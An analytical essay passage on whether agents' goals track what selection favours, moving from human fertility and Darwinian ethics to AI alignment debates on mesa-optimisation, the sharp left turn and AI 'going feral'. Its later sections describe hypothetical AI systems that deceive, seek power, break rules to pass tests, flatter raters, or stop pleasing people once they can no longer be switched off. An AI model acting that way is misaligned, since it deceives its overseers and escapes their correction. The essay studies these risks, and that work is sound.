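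Foot's reasoning starts with a description of how a species lives, such as "owls see in the dark". This is true of owls in general even if a few are blind. Seeing in the dark plays a part in how owls live, so an owl that can't has defective eyes, though a person who can't has nothing wrong with them. In the same way, Foot says, plants need strong roots and human beings need courage. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (Lott, 2018) explains that Foot called the logical connections among such judgements their "grammar".

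Levy (2009) points out that these judgements concern a trait's general role in the life of the species. A slow deer is defective even if a faster deer once runs into a trap. The defect also doesn't have to harm the animal that has it. A wolf that shares the pack's food without helping to hunt is defective even if it thrives.

On this view, Clara's father could say that her vow is a defect because having children is part of how human beings live. Foot disagreed. According to Levy, she thought that human good, unlike that of other animals, is not the same as self-maintenance and reproduction. People act on their understanding of what is worth doing. *Philippa Foot*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes her remark that while animals go for the good thing they see, "human beings go for what they see as good". So reasoning well about what to do is part of a good human life. Discussing celibacy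 in *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot said that being unable to have children is a defect, but that choosing not to have them need not be, because someone's work may give them good reason to give up family life.

Even for wolves, Foot's standard differs from relative fitness. A wolf that lets others take the risks of hunting may leave more pups than they do. Selection would then favour it, but on Foot's view it is still defective.

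Millum, in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, objects that Foot's judgements about living things require an evolutionary account of function. If a trait's function is whatever it did that caused selection to favour it, then free-riding could have a function just as hunting does, and fitness would be the standard after all. Foot's defenders can reply that people knew what roots and hearts do long before Darwin. That is a good reply about roots, but it is harder to say which human tendencies belong to the human way of life, since distrust of outsiders seems about as widespread as courage. If Foot excludes distrust because we have good reason to resist it, then she is using those reasons, rather than a description of the species, to decide which tendencies belong.

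The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that gains the ability to reason and can ask why it should help with the hunt just because wolves do. Clara can likewise ask why she should live as people typically do. Foot can answer that asking for reasons is itself typical of people, which seems right. But then Clara has to decide by reasoning, and her father's point about human nature is only one consideration among others.

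### Can evolved standards judge evolution?

The case against pursuing fitness relies on value judgements, such as that the sperm donor is not a model for other men. But evolution also shaped the brains that make these judgements. Ruse (1984), in *Genesis Revisited*, denies that whatever evolved is right, but adds that our only sense of what is right comes from evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops this worry into an argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

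Street's premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, to put their own children before strangers and to return kindness. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. The influence was mostly indirect. Selection acted on unreflective tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's readiness to help others that have groomed it, and tendencies like these later influenced people's considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our morality would presumably be different. Realists, who think truths about value are independent of what people value, therefore have to explain how selection is related to those truths.

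Suppose the realist says that selection's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about value. Street compares selection to the wind and tides pushing a boat that is meant to reach Bermuda. The boat could arrive by luck but probably won't, and likewise most of our value judgements are probably wrong. Reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can only test some values against others, and all of them are suspect.

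The realist could instead say that selection favoured people who could recognise truths about value. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that we might have evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to be fast. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is a poor scientific explanation. Noticing a fire is useful because fires burn people, but it's unclear how noticing an independent truth about childcare would help anyone reproduce. Parents who felt that they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, whether or not the feeling was correct. This explanation is simpler and also covers tendencies that many people reject on reflection, such as treating outsiders worse.

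Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that if survival is good, at least usually, then selection gave people a true belief by leading them to value survival. It did so because valuing survival helped them reproduce, not because the belief was true. Critics answer that this assumes the kind of value judgement that is in doubt. Realists can respond that we couldn't defend our eyesight without trusting some of what we see, although with eyesight we can at least explain why accuracy helped our ancestors.

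Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain value judgement is true and the other if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already faced. That may be right, but it doesn't establish which value judgements are true.

Another reply, in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that the argument proves too much. Selection also influenced how we judge evidence, so the same reasoning would imply that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street accepts that the argument probably extends this far, but many philosophers find that conclusion very hard to believe.

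Pain seems bad whatever anyone's attitudes are, which looks like a problem for Street. Street asks us to imagine a drug that makes a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. The patient would still have reason to let the leg heal, so as to walk, but the way the sensation feels would no longer be a reason to stop it. So the badness of pain seems to depend on our disliking it. Some realists agree, but say they only meant that value is independent of our beliefs and judgements, and that disliking a sensation is neither.

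Street's own solution is constructivism, the view that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. In the version Street sketches, Clara has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has one would survive scrutiny in light of all her other values. Selection supplied many of the values she starts with, but it didn't distort them, because there is no independent truth for them to match. She can still be mistaken, for instance if she distrusts outsiders and the distrust wouldn't survive comparison with her sympathy for the sick. One difficulty for constructivism is that a man who valued only the number of his descendants would be making no mistake in devoting his life to it, and a perfectly consistent torturer would be making no mistake in torturing people.

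None of these positions saves her father's argument. "Fitness is worth pursuing" is a value judgement too, so if selection has led our value judgements astray, we have no reason to trust that one. If selection made us good at recognising what is valuable, the fact that so few people want to live for fitness is evidence that it isn't worth pursuing. And if value depends on a person's own attitudes, fitness matters to Clara only if she would value it on reflection. But she can't exempt her concern for strangers from the same doubt just because it lowers her fitness, since the sympathy behind it probably evolved too.

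## Will continued selection remove goals that depart from fitness?

Clara has taken a vow of celibacy, and her brother is raising four children. If genes contributed to the difference, his children have probably inherited some of the variants that inclined him towards a large family, while Clara has no children to inherit hers. If this pattern continues for many generations, people who choose as she did should become rare. On this argument, people can choose goals that depart from fitness, and may have good reason to, but these departures are temporary because the descendants of people who chose otherwise will replace those who made them.

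Selection can remove goals that depart from fitness only if family sizes differ, children resemble their parents in how many children they have, and conditions stay steady enough for long enough for the effect to build up.

### The heritability of family size

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by checking whether identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, review heritability estimates for the number of children people have in countries where birth rates have fallen. Most lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling.

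The rise makes sense. Selection tends to use up genetic variation in traits closely tied to reproduction, because variants that reduce reproduction disappear. But once people had contraception and children became expensive, family size began to depend on differences that had hardly mattered before, such as how much someone wants a baby compared with a career. (Similarly, male jewel beetles with different tastes in females did equally well until people left bottles in the bush.) The differences that run in families are probably more in motivation than in physical fertility. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* notes that researchers have found no inherited differences in the ability to conceive in times without contraception.

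*The Biodemography of Fertility* gives estimates from zero to just over 40%, and warns that one population's figure can't be used to predict another's. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a study that controlled carefully for outside influences and found about 15%.

Collins and Page used 0.3 to project the world's population. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would hover around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

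$$\Delta f = h^2(\theta - f).$$

Here $f$ is the average number of children per family, $\Delta f$ is its change in one generation, $h^2$ is the heritability, and $\theta$ is the size of the family that the average child comes from. $\theta$ is larger than $f$ because large families contain more of the children. If three couples have one, two and three children, the average couple has 2, but the average child belongs to a family of (1 + 4 + 9)/6, or about 2.3. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which $\theta$ is always $f+1$. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation. (Since $\theta - f$ is the variance in family size divided by its average, this is Fisher's fundamental theorem applied to numbers of children.)

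At that rate, a country with a fertility of 1.5 would return to 2.1 in two generations, or about sixty years. With a heritability of 0.15, it would take twice as long. In Collins and Page's median projection for 2100, Europe's fertility is 2.46, compared with 1.83 under the United Nations' method. The world population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

So far, fertility has fallen instead of rising. The same projection had the world's rate falling from 2.52 in 2010–15 to 2.21 at the end of the century, but the actual rate was already about 2.2 in 2024. The equation implies an increase of more than two children in the average family over the seven or eight generations since French couples began limiting births, yet the French still average fewer than two children.

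The genetic effect may still be present, since fertility might have fallen even further without it, but changes in how people live have outweighed it. Collins and Page say that cultural or environmental change could speed up or slow down the increase they project. Most demographers expect fertility to keep falling, according to Arenberg and colleagues (2022).

### Selection in Iceland

Geneticists can also look for selection directly in people's DNA. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied genetic variants associated with more schooling. These variants are relevant because staying in school longer makes early parenthood harder. The team used data on about 279,000 people from other studies to estimate how strongly each of 620,000 genetic markers is associated with schooling, then added up each Icelander's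 markers to get a score. The score explains only 3.7% of the variation in schooling.

Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, women whose genetic score for educational attainment was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. The main reason was that people with higher scores had children later. Mothers with the higher score had their first child about seven months later, and the overall difference disappears if children born to women aged 21 or younger and men aged 22 or younger are left out. High-scoring women also had fewer children than other women with the same amount of schooling, so the variants don't reduce fertility only by keeping people at university.

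To see how fast this changes the population, take the mothers first. They pass on half their genes, and the women averaged 2.84 children, so their contribution to the average score is

$$\frac{-0.084/2}{2.84} \approx -0.015$$

standard deviations per generation. After adding the fathers and allowing for the later births of high scorers, Kong and colleagues put the decline at about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. This roughly agrees with the trend they measured among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Since the score captures only some of the relevant genes, the full genetic component could be declining two or three times as fast.

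Even so, it would take more than three hundred years to fall by one standard deviation, and a thousand at the measured rate. Meanwhile, Kári Stefánsson, one of the study's authors, pointed out in a statement quoted by ZME Science that Icelanders have been getting more education. Progress Educational Trust's *Education genes linked to lower fertility are declining* quotes a comment that evolution requires something to happen consistently over many generations.

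That consistency is doubtful here. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that education and family size were linked in opposite ways in women and men. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* gives an economic reason why the link might vary. Higher pay makes children more affordable, but it also increases the earnings lost by spending time on them, and either effect can be larger. If childcare became cheap, selection might start to favour the variants it has been removing.

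### Two types of family

Changing conditions can delay the replacement of people like Clara. Culture might also prevent it permanently, if other people's children keep adopting goals like hers. A simple model makes this precise.

Suppose that high-fertility families have 2.5 children and low-fertility families have 1.5. Children follow their parents, whether through genes or upbringing, except that a share $d$ of those from high-fertility families adopt low fertility. Perhaps they move to a city and like how people live there. If high-fertility families make up a share $p$ of one generation, their share of the next is

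$$p' = \frac{2.5(1-d)\,p}{2.5p+1.5(1-p)} = \frac{2.5(1-d)\,p}{1.5+p}.$$

The share stops changing when $1.5+p = 2.5(1-d)$, and so it settles at

$$p = 1-2.5d.$$

If high-fertility families start at 10% of the population, the results are:

| Share of their children who adopt low fertility ($d$) | High-fertility share after 10 generations | Final share | Final average number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
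| 0 | 95% | 100% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 75% | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0% | 1.5 |

If nobody switches, the low-fertility type dies out, as the argument predicts. But if one child in five switches ($d = 0.2$), half of all families keep having 1.5 children for as long as the switching continues. If $d$ is 0.4 or more, the high-fertility type disappears, even though its families always have more children. Dawkins's celibate priests can likewise persist by recruiting from other people's families. Culture can thus sustain a departure from fitness that genetic selection alone would remove, but the population may still shrink. With $d$ at 0.2 and a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is about 5% smaller than the last.

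The model assumes that nobody moves from the low type to the high one, that couples never come from different types of family, that everyone has children at the same age, and that $d$ never changes. The last assumption matters most. Suppose some high-fertility families lose 20% of their children to low fertility and others lose only 10%. Relative to the first group, the second then grows by 12.5% each generation and more than triples after ten generations. If families can pass on whatever keeps their children in the high type, selection will lower $d$.

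The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, may be an example. They have around six children per family, and roughly 85% stay in the community. That leaves about five per couple, far more than are needed to replace the parents.

Collins and Page describe a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) that ends in a similar way. A low-fertility lifestyle first spreads quickly by imitation, but some people still prefer large families, and their descendants gradually bring fertility back up. For departures from fitness to last, culture probably has to keep producing new attractions as fast as families become resistant to the old ones. It has done so for the past two centuries, but nobody knows whether it will continue.

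Even if selection led everyone to have large families, people's behaviour would come closer to what selection favours, but they still wouldn't be aiming at fitness. They might have many children because they adore babies, belong to a religion that forbids contraception or are careless about using it. Selection would favour any of these as long as it led to more children, just as it once favoured a taste for sugar.

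### When minds can be copied

Human generations take decades, and children often differ from their parents. Two well-known forecasts are about what would happen if minds ran on computers and could copy themselves accurately within days.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that competition could gradually eliminate traits that don't help agents compete. Humour, art and play may have evolved partly as ways to show off one's abilities to partners and allies. If a future economy has more efficient ways to prove ability, agents who give up such pleasures and devote all their resources to work and copying will outgrow the rest. For example, if a lineage uses 5% of its resources for music, and so grows 5% less per round of copying, it would be only 0.6% the size of an initially equal rival after a hundred rounds, or a little over eight years if each round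 takes a month. In Bostrom's bleaker scenario, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is thriving but contains no conscious beings. He presents these as possibilities, and argues that a long history of progress doesn't rule them out.

Robin Hanson argues in *This Is the Dream Time* (2009) that the present is a rare period in which wealth has grown faster than population, so people can keep beliefs and habits that do nothing to increase their number of descendants. Such a period can't last if populations keep growing. A population that grew by 1% a year for ten thousand years would multiply by about $10^{43}$, and no plausible supply of resources could keep up. Hanson therefore expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence, where every expensive habit reduces the number of children people have. In *Future Fertility* he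 also warns against relying on introspection to predict what people will want, and mentions women who came to badly want children when they were older.

Both forecasts hold only if agents differ in their goals, pass them on reliably and compete for the same resources, and nobody can stop the competition. Bostrom thinks coordination could stop it, and his main proposal is a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could, for instance, tax copying or subsidise music. Dawkins's point that people can foresee the result of a contest among hawks and agree to act like doves also applies here. But the agreement would have to cover everyone, because a single country that allowed unlimited copying could outgrow the others. It would also have to come before the copiers were too powerful to restrain. A singleton could also enforce terrible goals,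 and it would have no competitor to replace it.

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas applies the argument to artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis, popularised by Bostrom, says that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Suppose several very capable AI systems all want to make paper clips, and an error removes this goal from one of them. That system no longer uses resources to make paper clips, so it grows faster and eventually displaces the rest. Berglas therefore considers a goal given to an AI unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point.

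Readers replied that selection needs many rounds of copying and competition, while the first such AI might guard its goal against errors and destroy rivals before they became dangerous. Another reply is that a patient paper-clip maker need not fall behind. If it values paper clips in the distant future as much as those it could make today, it can put all its resources into growth now and make paper clips later. This seems right, and it also limits Bostrom's argument, since agents lose ground in competition by using resources on a goal, not merely by having one. But the reply doesn't help agents who want something soon, such as music this year. It also assumes that the competition will eventually end, since otherwise the paper-clip maker could never switch from growth to making paper clips without falling behind.

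### Natural selection or domestication?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection is already acting on AI systems and will make them selfish. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, summarises his argument before replying to it. He reasons that Lewontin's three conditions hold because AI systems differ from one another, later versions inherit features of earlier ones, and companies keep and extend the versions that do well. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who can repay favours, and Hendrycks doubts that these will hold between people and far more capable AI systems. Competition also pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective agents, which he expects to be deceptive and power-seeking.

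Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold, but point out that they also hold for dogs. Breeders have selected most dogs for friendliness, and a dog that attacks people usually doesn't get to breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that blind selection favours selfishness, but that people guide the selection of AI systems. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers introduce changes on purpose and sometimes redesign whole systems. They also copy good ideas from competitors' products, which mixes the lines of descent that selection works on.

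As for competition, Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, replies that companies can compete ruthlessly without making ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers demand safety. Even hostile governments have no use for weapons that turn on their makers.

The comparison with dogs answers the claim that any selection among AI systems must favour selfish ones, but it is less reassuring about what breeders will get. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that people can select only for what they can see, and the chickens that grow too fast to walk properly show that guided selection can produce harmful traits that nobody wanted. Customers may also not notice when a company's AI deceives them, whereas passengers find out when an aeroplane crashes. Hendrycks's argument requires only that buyers reward results and can't easily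 check how an agent got them.

There is less disagreement about what would happen without guidance. Boudry calls an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without supervision.

In a 2026 paper whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make much the same distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, people control copying and decide what counts as success, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. They think ecosystem scenarios may come soon, and want people's control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. In Quillette's *Why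 AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry disputes their warning, but he agrees with them that the debate pays too much attention to whether AI reaches human-level intelligence, since an antibiotic-resistant bacterium is dangerous without any intelligence.

### The price of departing from what people reward

Two mathematical models from November 2026 help show what guided selection can and can't preserve. The first, in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), follows a lineage of copies of one AI agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule that conflicts with it. People then reward one of the two actions. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces the same number of new copies, and the others produce none.

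Suppose people reward the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A single copy has the best chance of success if it always does the task. But a lineage whose copies all did this would die out the first time people rewarded the rule. Brennan and colleagues prove that a lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies do the task and 20% obey the rule, matching how often people reward each. If people reward the task with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the copies do it, the lineage's growth rate falls short of the best possible by

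$$p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

per generation. With $p = 0.8$, this gives:

| Copies that do the task | Loss of growth per generation | Typical size after 100 generations, relative to the best lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.026 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.044 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.193 | 4 billionths |
| 100% | unlimited | extinct |

A small departure barely slows a lineage's growth in any one generation, but the effect compounds. In the model, a departure is any difference from what people actually reward, whether or not they should reward it. If they never reward breaking a rule, the fastest-growing lineage never breaks it. If a company instead copies agents based on an automatic test that checks only whether they finished the task, the fastest-growing lineage always finishes it.

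Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that learn from rewards. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times, and people have rewarded it for following a rule every time. If a test then rewards only the task, the agent takes 100 rounds to reach the point where it breaks the rule at least half the time, but it is more likely than not to break the rule at least once within 12 rounds. An agent that gives recent experience much more weight can switch after about seven rounds, no matter how long people had rewarded it for following the rule.

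The advice to split copies 80 to 20 depends on all copies sharing the same luck. If people rewarded each copy independently, the lineage would do best by always choosing the task, even though people occasionally prefer the rule. Brennan and colleagues tested their learning results only on small neural networks and leave open whether language models behave the same way.

The second model, by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, asks when selection would preserve behaviour that helps people at some cost to the AI. If the help merely makes people better off in general, selection won't preserve it, because rival lineages share the benefits without paying. People have to direct their support to the AI systems that helped them. Let $c$ be the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping, $B$ the reward people offer as a fraction of those resources,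 and $s$ how often they judge correctly whether it helped. Selection favours helping all the time if

$$(2s-1)B \ge c.$$

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with $2s-1$, a measure of how accurately people judge, in place of relatedness. If helping lowers fitness by 10% and people judge correctly 90% of the time, the reward has to raise it by at least 12.5%.

Smaller incentives preserve less helping. Suppose people give no rewards and only repair AI systems after a breakdown that hits a whole lineage, which happens in 2% of generations. If helping lowers fitness by 10%, selection favours helping at most 20% of the time. It favours no helping if people judge correctly less than about 86% of the time. Even if people always judge correctly, it favours none once AI systems can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

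These figures come from a very simplified model, but they make the idea of going feral more exact. Selection can stop favouring helpfulness simply because AI systems come to need people less, even if they never escape. Lo and Zhao also find that helpfulness established through strict control gradually disappears after the control ends, unless people's support still favours it. Judging AI systems takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still share the benefits. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by leaving the work to others, so people may stop judging carefully even while AI systems still depend on them.

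## What does the human case show about the goals of trained AI systems?

People who worry about advanced AI often cite human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Companies that train AI systems to be helpful may likewise get systems with different goals.

In the usual version of this comparison, training by gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, since both make small local improvements. The training score corresponds to fitness, and the trained network to an organism. Deployment, when people start using the network for real work, corresponds to the modern environment, which contains things our ancestors never encountered, such as ice cream.

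The comparison between evolution and AI training only needs natural selection to act like a loss function. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for anyone to depart from, but concedes that the argument is easy to repair in this way.

A more important difference is that AI developers, unlike natural selection, have goals. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give sound medical advice, and trains it to get high ratings from patients. The ratings may not reflect how good the advice is, and the chatbot may end up wanting something other than high ratings. Only the second problem has a counterpart in evolution, because nobody chose fitness as a measure of something else. A chatbot that wanted high ratings for their own sake would be like a person who wants fitness. It might still disappoint the company, since flattery could earn better ratings than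 good advice.

### Base and mesa-objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the problems of closing these gaps. Outer alignment means making the score match what the developers want, and inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the score.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to keep water in the bottle. A plant isn't one either, since it only follows rules of thumb left by past selection, whereas a person can compare plans.

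Training is the base optimiser, and the score it uses to compare networks is the base objective. If searching for good plans helps with the task, training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the standard it uses to judge its plans is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores during training.

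For example, suppose programmers train a system to find its way through mazes in which every door is red and nothing else is. The base objective is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the system reaches a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In these mazes, a different objective gives exactly the same scores:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the system reaches something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Both objectives therefore earn the same scores, however long the training lasts. If the programmers then move the system to mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the doors or for the red objects, and it may be equally good at reaching either. Hubinger and colleagues call it pseudo-aligned if it heads for the red objects. Male jewel beetles were in a similar position when they came across beer bottles in the bush and tried to mate with them because they resembled females.

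Hubinger and colleagues use human brains to illustrate a mesa-optimiser. Someone who decides not to have children may be doing well by their own objective but badly by natural selection's. Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy only as an illustration and, "to some extent, an existence proof". They warn in a footnote that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that the analogy won't stand up to intense scrutiny.

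### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much stronger lesson. In 2022 Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI quickly becomes capable in many fields at once while its earlier good behaviour fails to carry over. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes the central comparison. Apes ate because they were hungry, not because they had worked out that eating would help spread their genes. When their descendants became able to work this out, they still ate because they enjoyed food, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

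In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What developers train a mind to do tells them little about what it will want outside the conditions of training.
2. A mismatch that is small in training can become large once the AI has new options.
3. Developers won't find every mismatch in time, because some will appear only after the AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs.
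4. Developers can't reliably fix the mismatches they do find.
5. A superhuman AI with almost any goal other than people's welfare would use up what people need to live.
6. So if anyone builds such an AI with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

Evolution is evidence for the first two premises. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, gives examples for the first: an observer of early humans could hardly have foreseen their descendants' enthusiasm for ice cream, artificial sweeteners or contraception. For the second, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty foods led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented Oreos and Doritos.

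The other premises need separate support. Bearing on the third, AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* reports the argument that engineers know even less about how a network's billions of parameters produce its behaviour than biologists know about how DNA does. The fifth premise isn't about training. Evolution doesn't have to support the whole argument, though critics sometimes write as if it does. The book itself grants that if all the mismatches appeared early and had easy solutions, AI would be deadly only if fools built it.

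### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weaker conclusion people draw from the human case is that training an AI system for something does not necessarily make that thing its goal. The stronger one is that training will, by default, give the system a disastrous goal.

The human case is enough to show that an agent's goals need not match what the process that shaped it selects for, because that claim needs only one example. It is weak evidence that goals differ by default, since that is a claim about what usually happens and humans are only one species. Other species don't want fitness either, but they can't think about it, so they provide little evidence about creatures that can.

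Soares makes a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He hopes it is uncontroversial that people don't literally optimise for fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. His more controversial claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that our values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This claim is still weaker than saying everyone would die. One reader of Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) imagines an AI that wants to make endless squiggles but also likes people, a preference that is easier to satisfy. It might set aside a dozen solar systems for a proper human utopia and fill the rest of the universe with squiggles. People treat fitness similarly, since most have some children and spend much of their effort on other things.

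Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, sets out the standard argument in three steps: evolution optimised humans for fitness, humans don't explicitly optimise for it, and so we shouldn't expect an AI optimised for human values to optimise for them. Sotala doubts the first step because the traits that selection favours keep changing. He thinks the second is misleading because people still want most of what selection led them to want.

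In the discussion below the essay, Sotala fully accepted the weak conclusion that developers who train an AI to pursue a goal in one setting have no particular reason to expect it to keep pursuing that goal in a very different one. He rejected the claim that human history gives them strong reason to expect the goal to change beyond recognition.

A reader replied that the weak conclusion is enough to justify worry. General motives such as curiosity and fear of death don't specify what to do, so they can lead to new behaviour when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people set up vaccine factories and international agencies and wiped out smallpox, without acquiring any new desire. Similarly, an AI with a strange goal might please people for as long as they can switch it off, then stop when they no longer can, without any change in its goal.

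Sotala answered that people from the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox and probably cheered the doctors. If an AI extended its motives to new situations in that way, we would generally be happy with the result.

Ancient people would have cheered because they shared the doctors' motives. Developers will be pleased too if training gave their AI the motives they wanted. If it learned a stand-in instead, such as the redness of the doors, the results will be worse the more consistently it pursues that goal in new situations. The human case shows that a stand-in is possible, but it gives no reliable estimate of how likely a trained network is to learn one.

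### Is a lifetime a better comparison?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the human case supports neither conclusion. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the usual comparison matches up the wrong things. Selection didn't adjust the connections in anyone's brain. It adjusted genes, which determine how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and the brain then learned for itself. Gradient descent adjusts the network's own parameters, so training is more like learning within a lifetime. Byrnes also prefers this comparison:

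| AI development | Usual comparison | Pope and Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' search for better training methods | – | Natural selection |
| Training code, including the reward | – | Genome, including innate rewards |
| Training | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime |
| Trained network | Organism | Adult |

On this view, children who grow up with ice cream learn to like it because their brains reward them for eating it, so ice cream isn't an example of a trained mind meeting something new. Hunter-gatherers and modern people are therefore the results of two training runs with different data, and it is no surprise that they want different things.

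Pope explains the sudden growth in human abilities in a similar way. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while selection takes a single step. In most animals, nearly all of that learning disappears at death. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar source of unused learning to draw on, because they already put most of their computing power into training the network itself.

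Pope compares learning about AI from evolution to learning about cars from a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers only need to avoid using landmines, and needn't worry that cars in general tend to explode.

Kulveit replied that we don't understand human history well enough to say what the landmine was. Many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make it, which seems useful for imitation. If passing on learning was so valuable and the means already existed, it is odd that only humans benefited so much. Perhaps culture was a second evolutionary search that started by luck, in which case something equally sudden could happen with AI. One commenter objected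 that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge without language, which seems right about beavers. But this part of the dispute is about how fast abilities grow, and provides little evidence about goals.

Another critic questioned Pope's claim that the human case provides no evidence at all. If people had turned out to pursue fitness single-mindedly, and civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, we would find that reassuring about AI. What actually happened must therefore be at least a little worrying. This is right unless we are certain that the two cases have nothing relevant in common, though the effect may be small. Suppose someone is 80% sure that Pope is right. In that case, they think people had a 60% chance of departing from fitness whatever is true of AI. If Pope is wrong, they put the chance at 90% if training tends to produce unintended goals and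 30% if it doesn't. Seeing that people did depart from fitness then multiplies the odds of unintended goals in AI by

$$\frac{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.9}{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.3} = \frac{0.66}{0.54} \approx 1.2,$$

which would move them from 50% to 55%.

The same critic was not much reassured by the idea of separate training runs. If the same kind of brain wants different things after learning from different data, then a mind's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, and companies keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods.

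The idea also doesn't fit every case. Many women who took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up before it existed. They were adults with settled desires when the new option appeared, so their situation was much closer to deployment than to training. Pope could answer that adults never stop learning, but an AI system could also keep learning after deployment.

Pope wrote before companies routinely trained language models to reason at length before answering. One commenter has since suggested that very long reasoning on hard problems comes close to the powerful inner learning that Pope thought no sensible developer would create. The resemblance is only partial, because a model starts each problem with everything it learned in training, including much about what people value, while a newborn has to learn nearly everything.

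Pope and Byrnes's comparison still seems better for most purposes, but it also supports the weak conclusion. People don't simply want whatever their brains would reward most. Byrnes, for example, doesn't want to take cocaine. The comparison is more encouraging about what people want instead, because many come to care deeply about the friends and children who were the source of the rewards.

### Keeping the criterion constant

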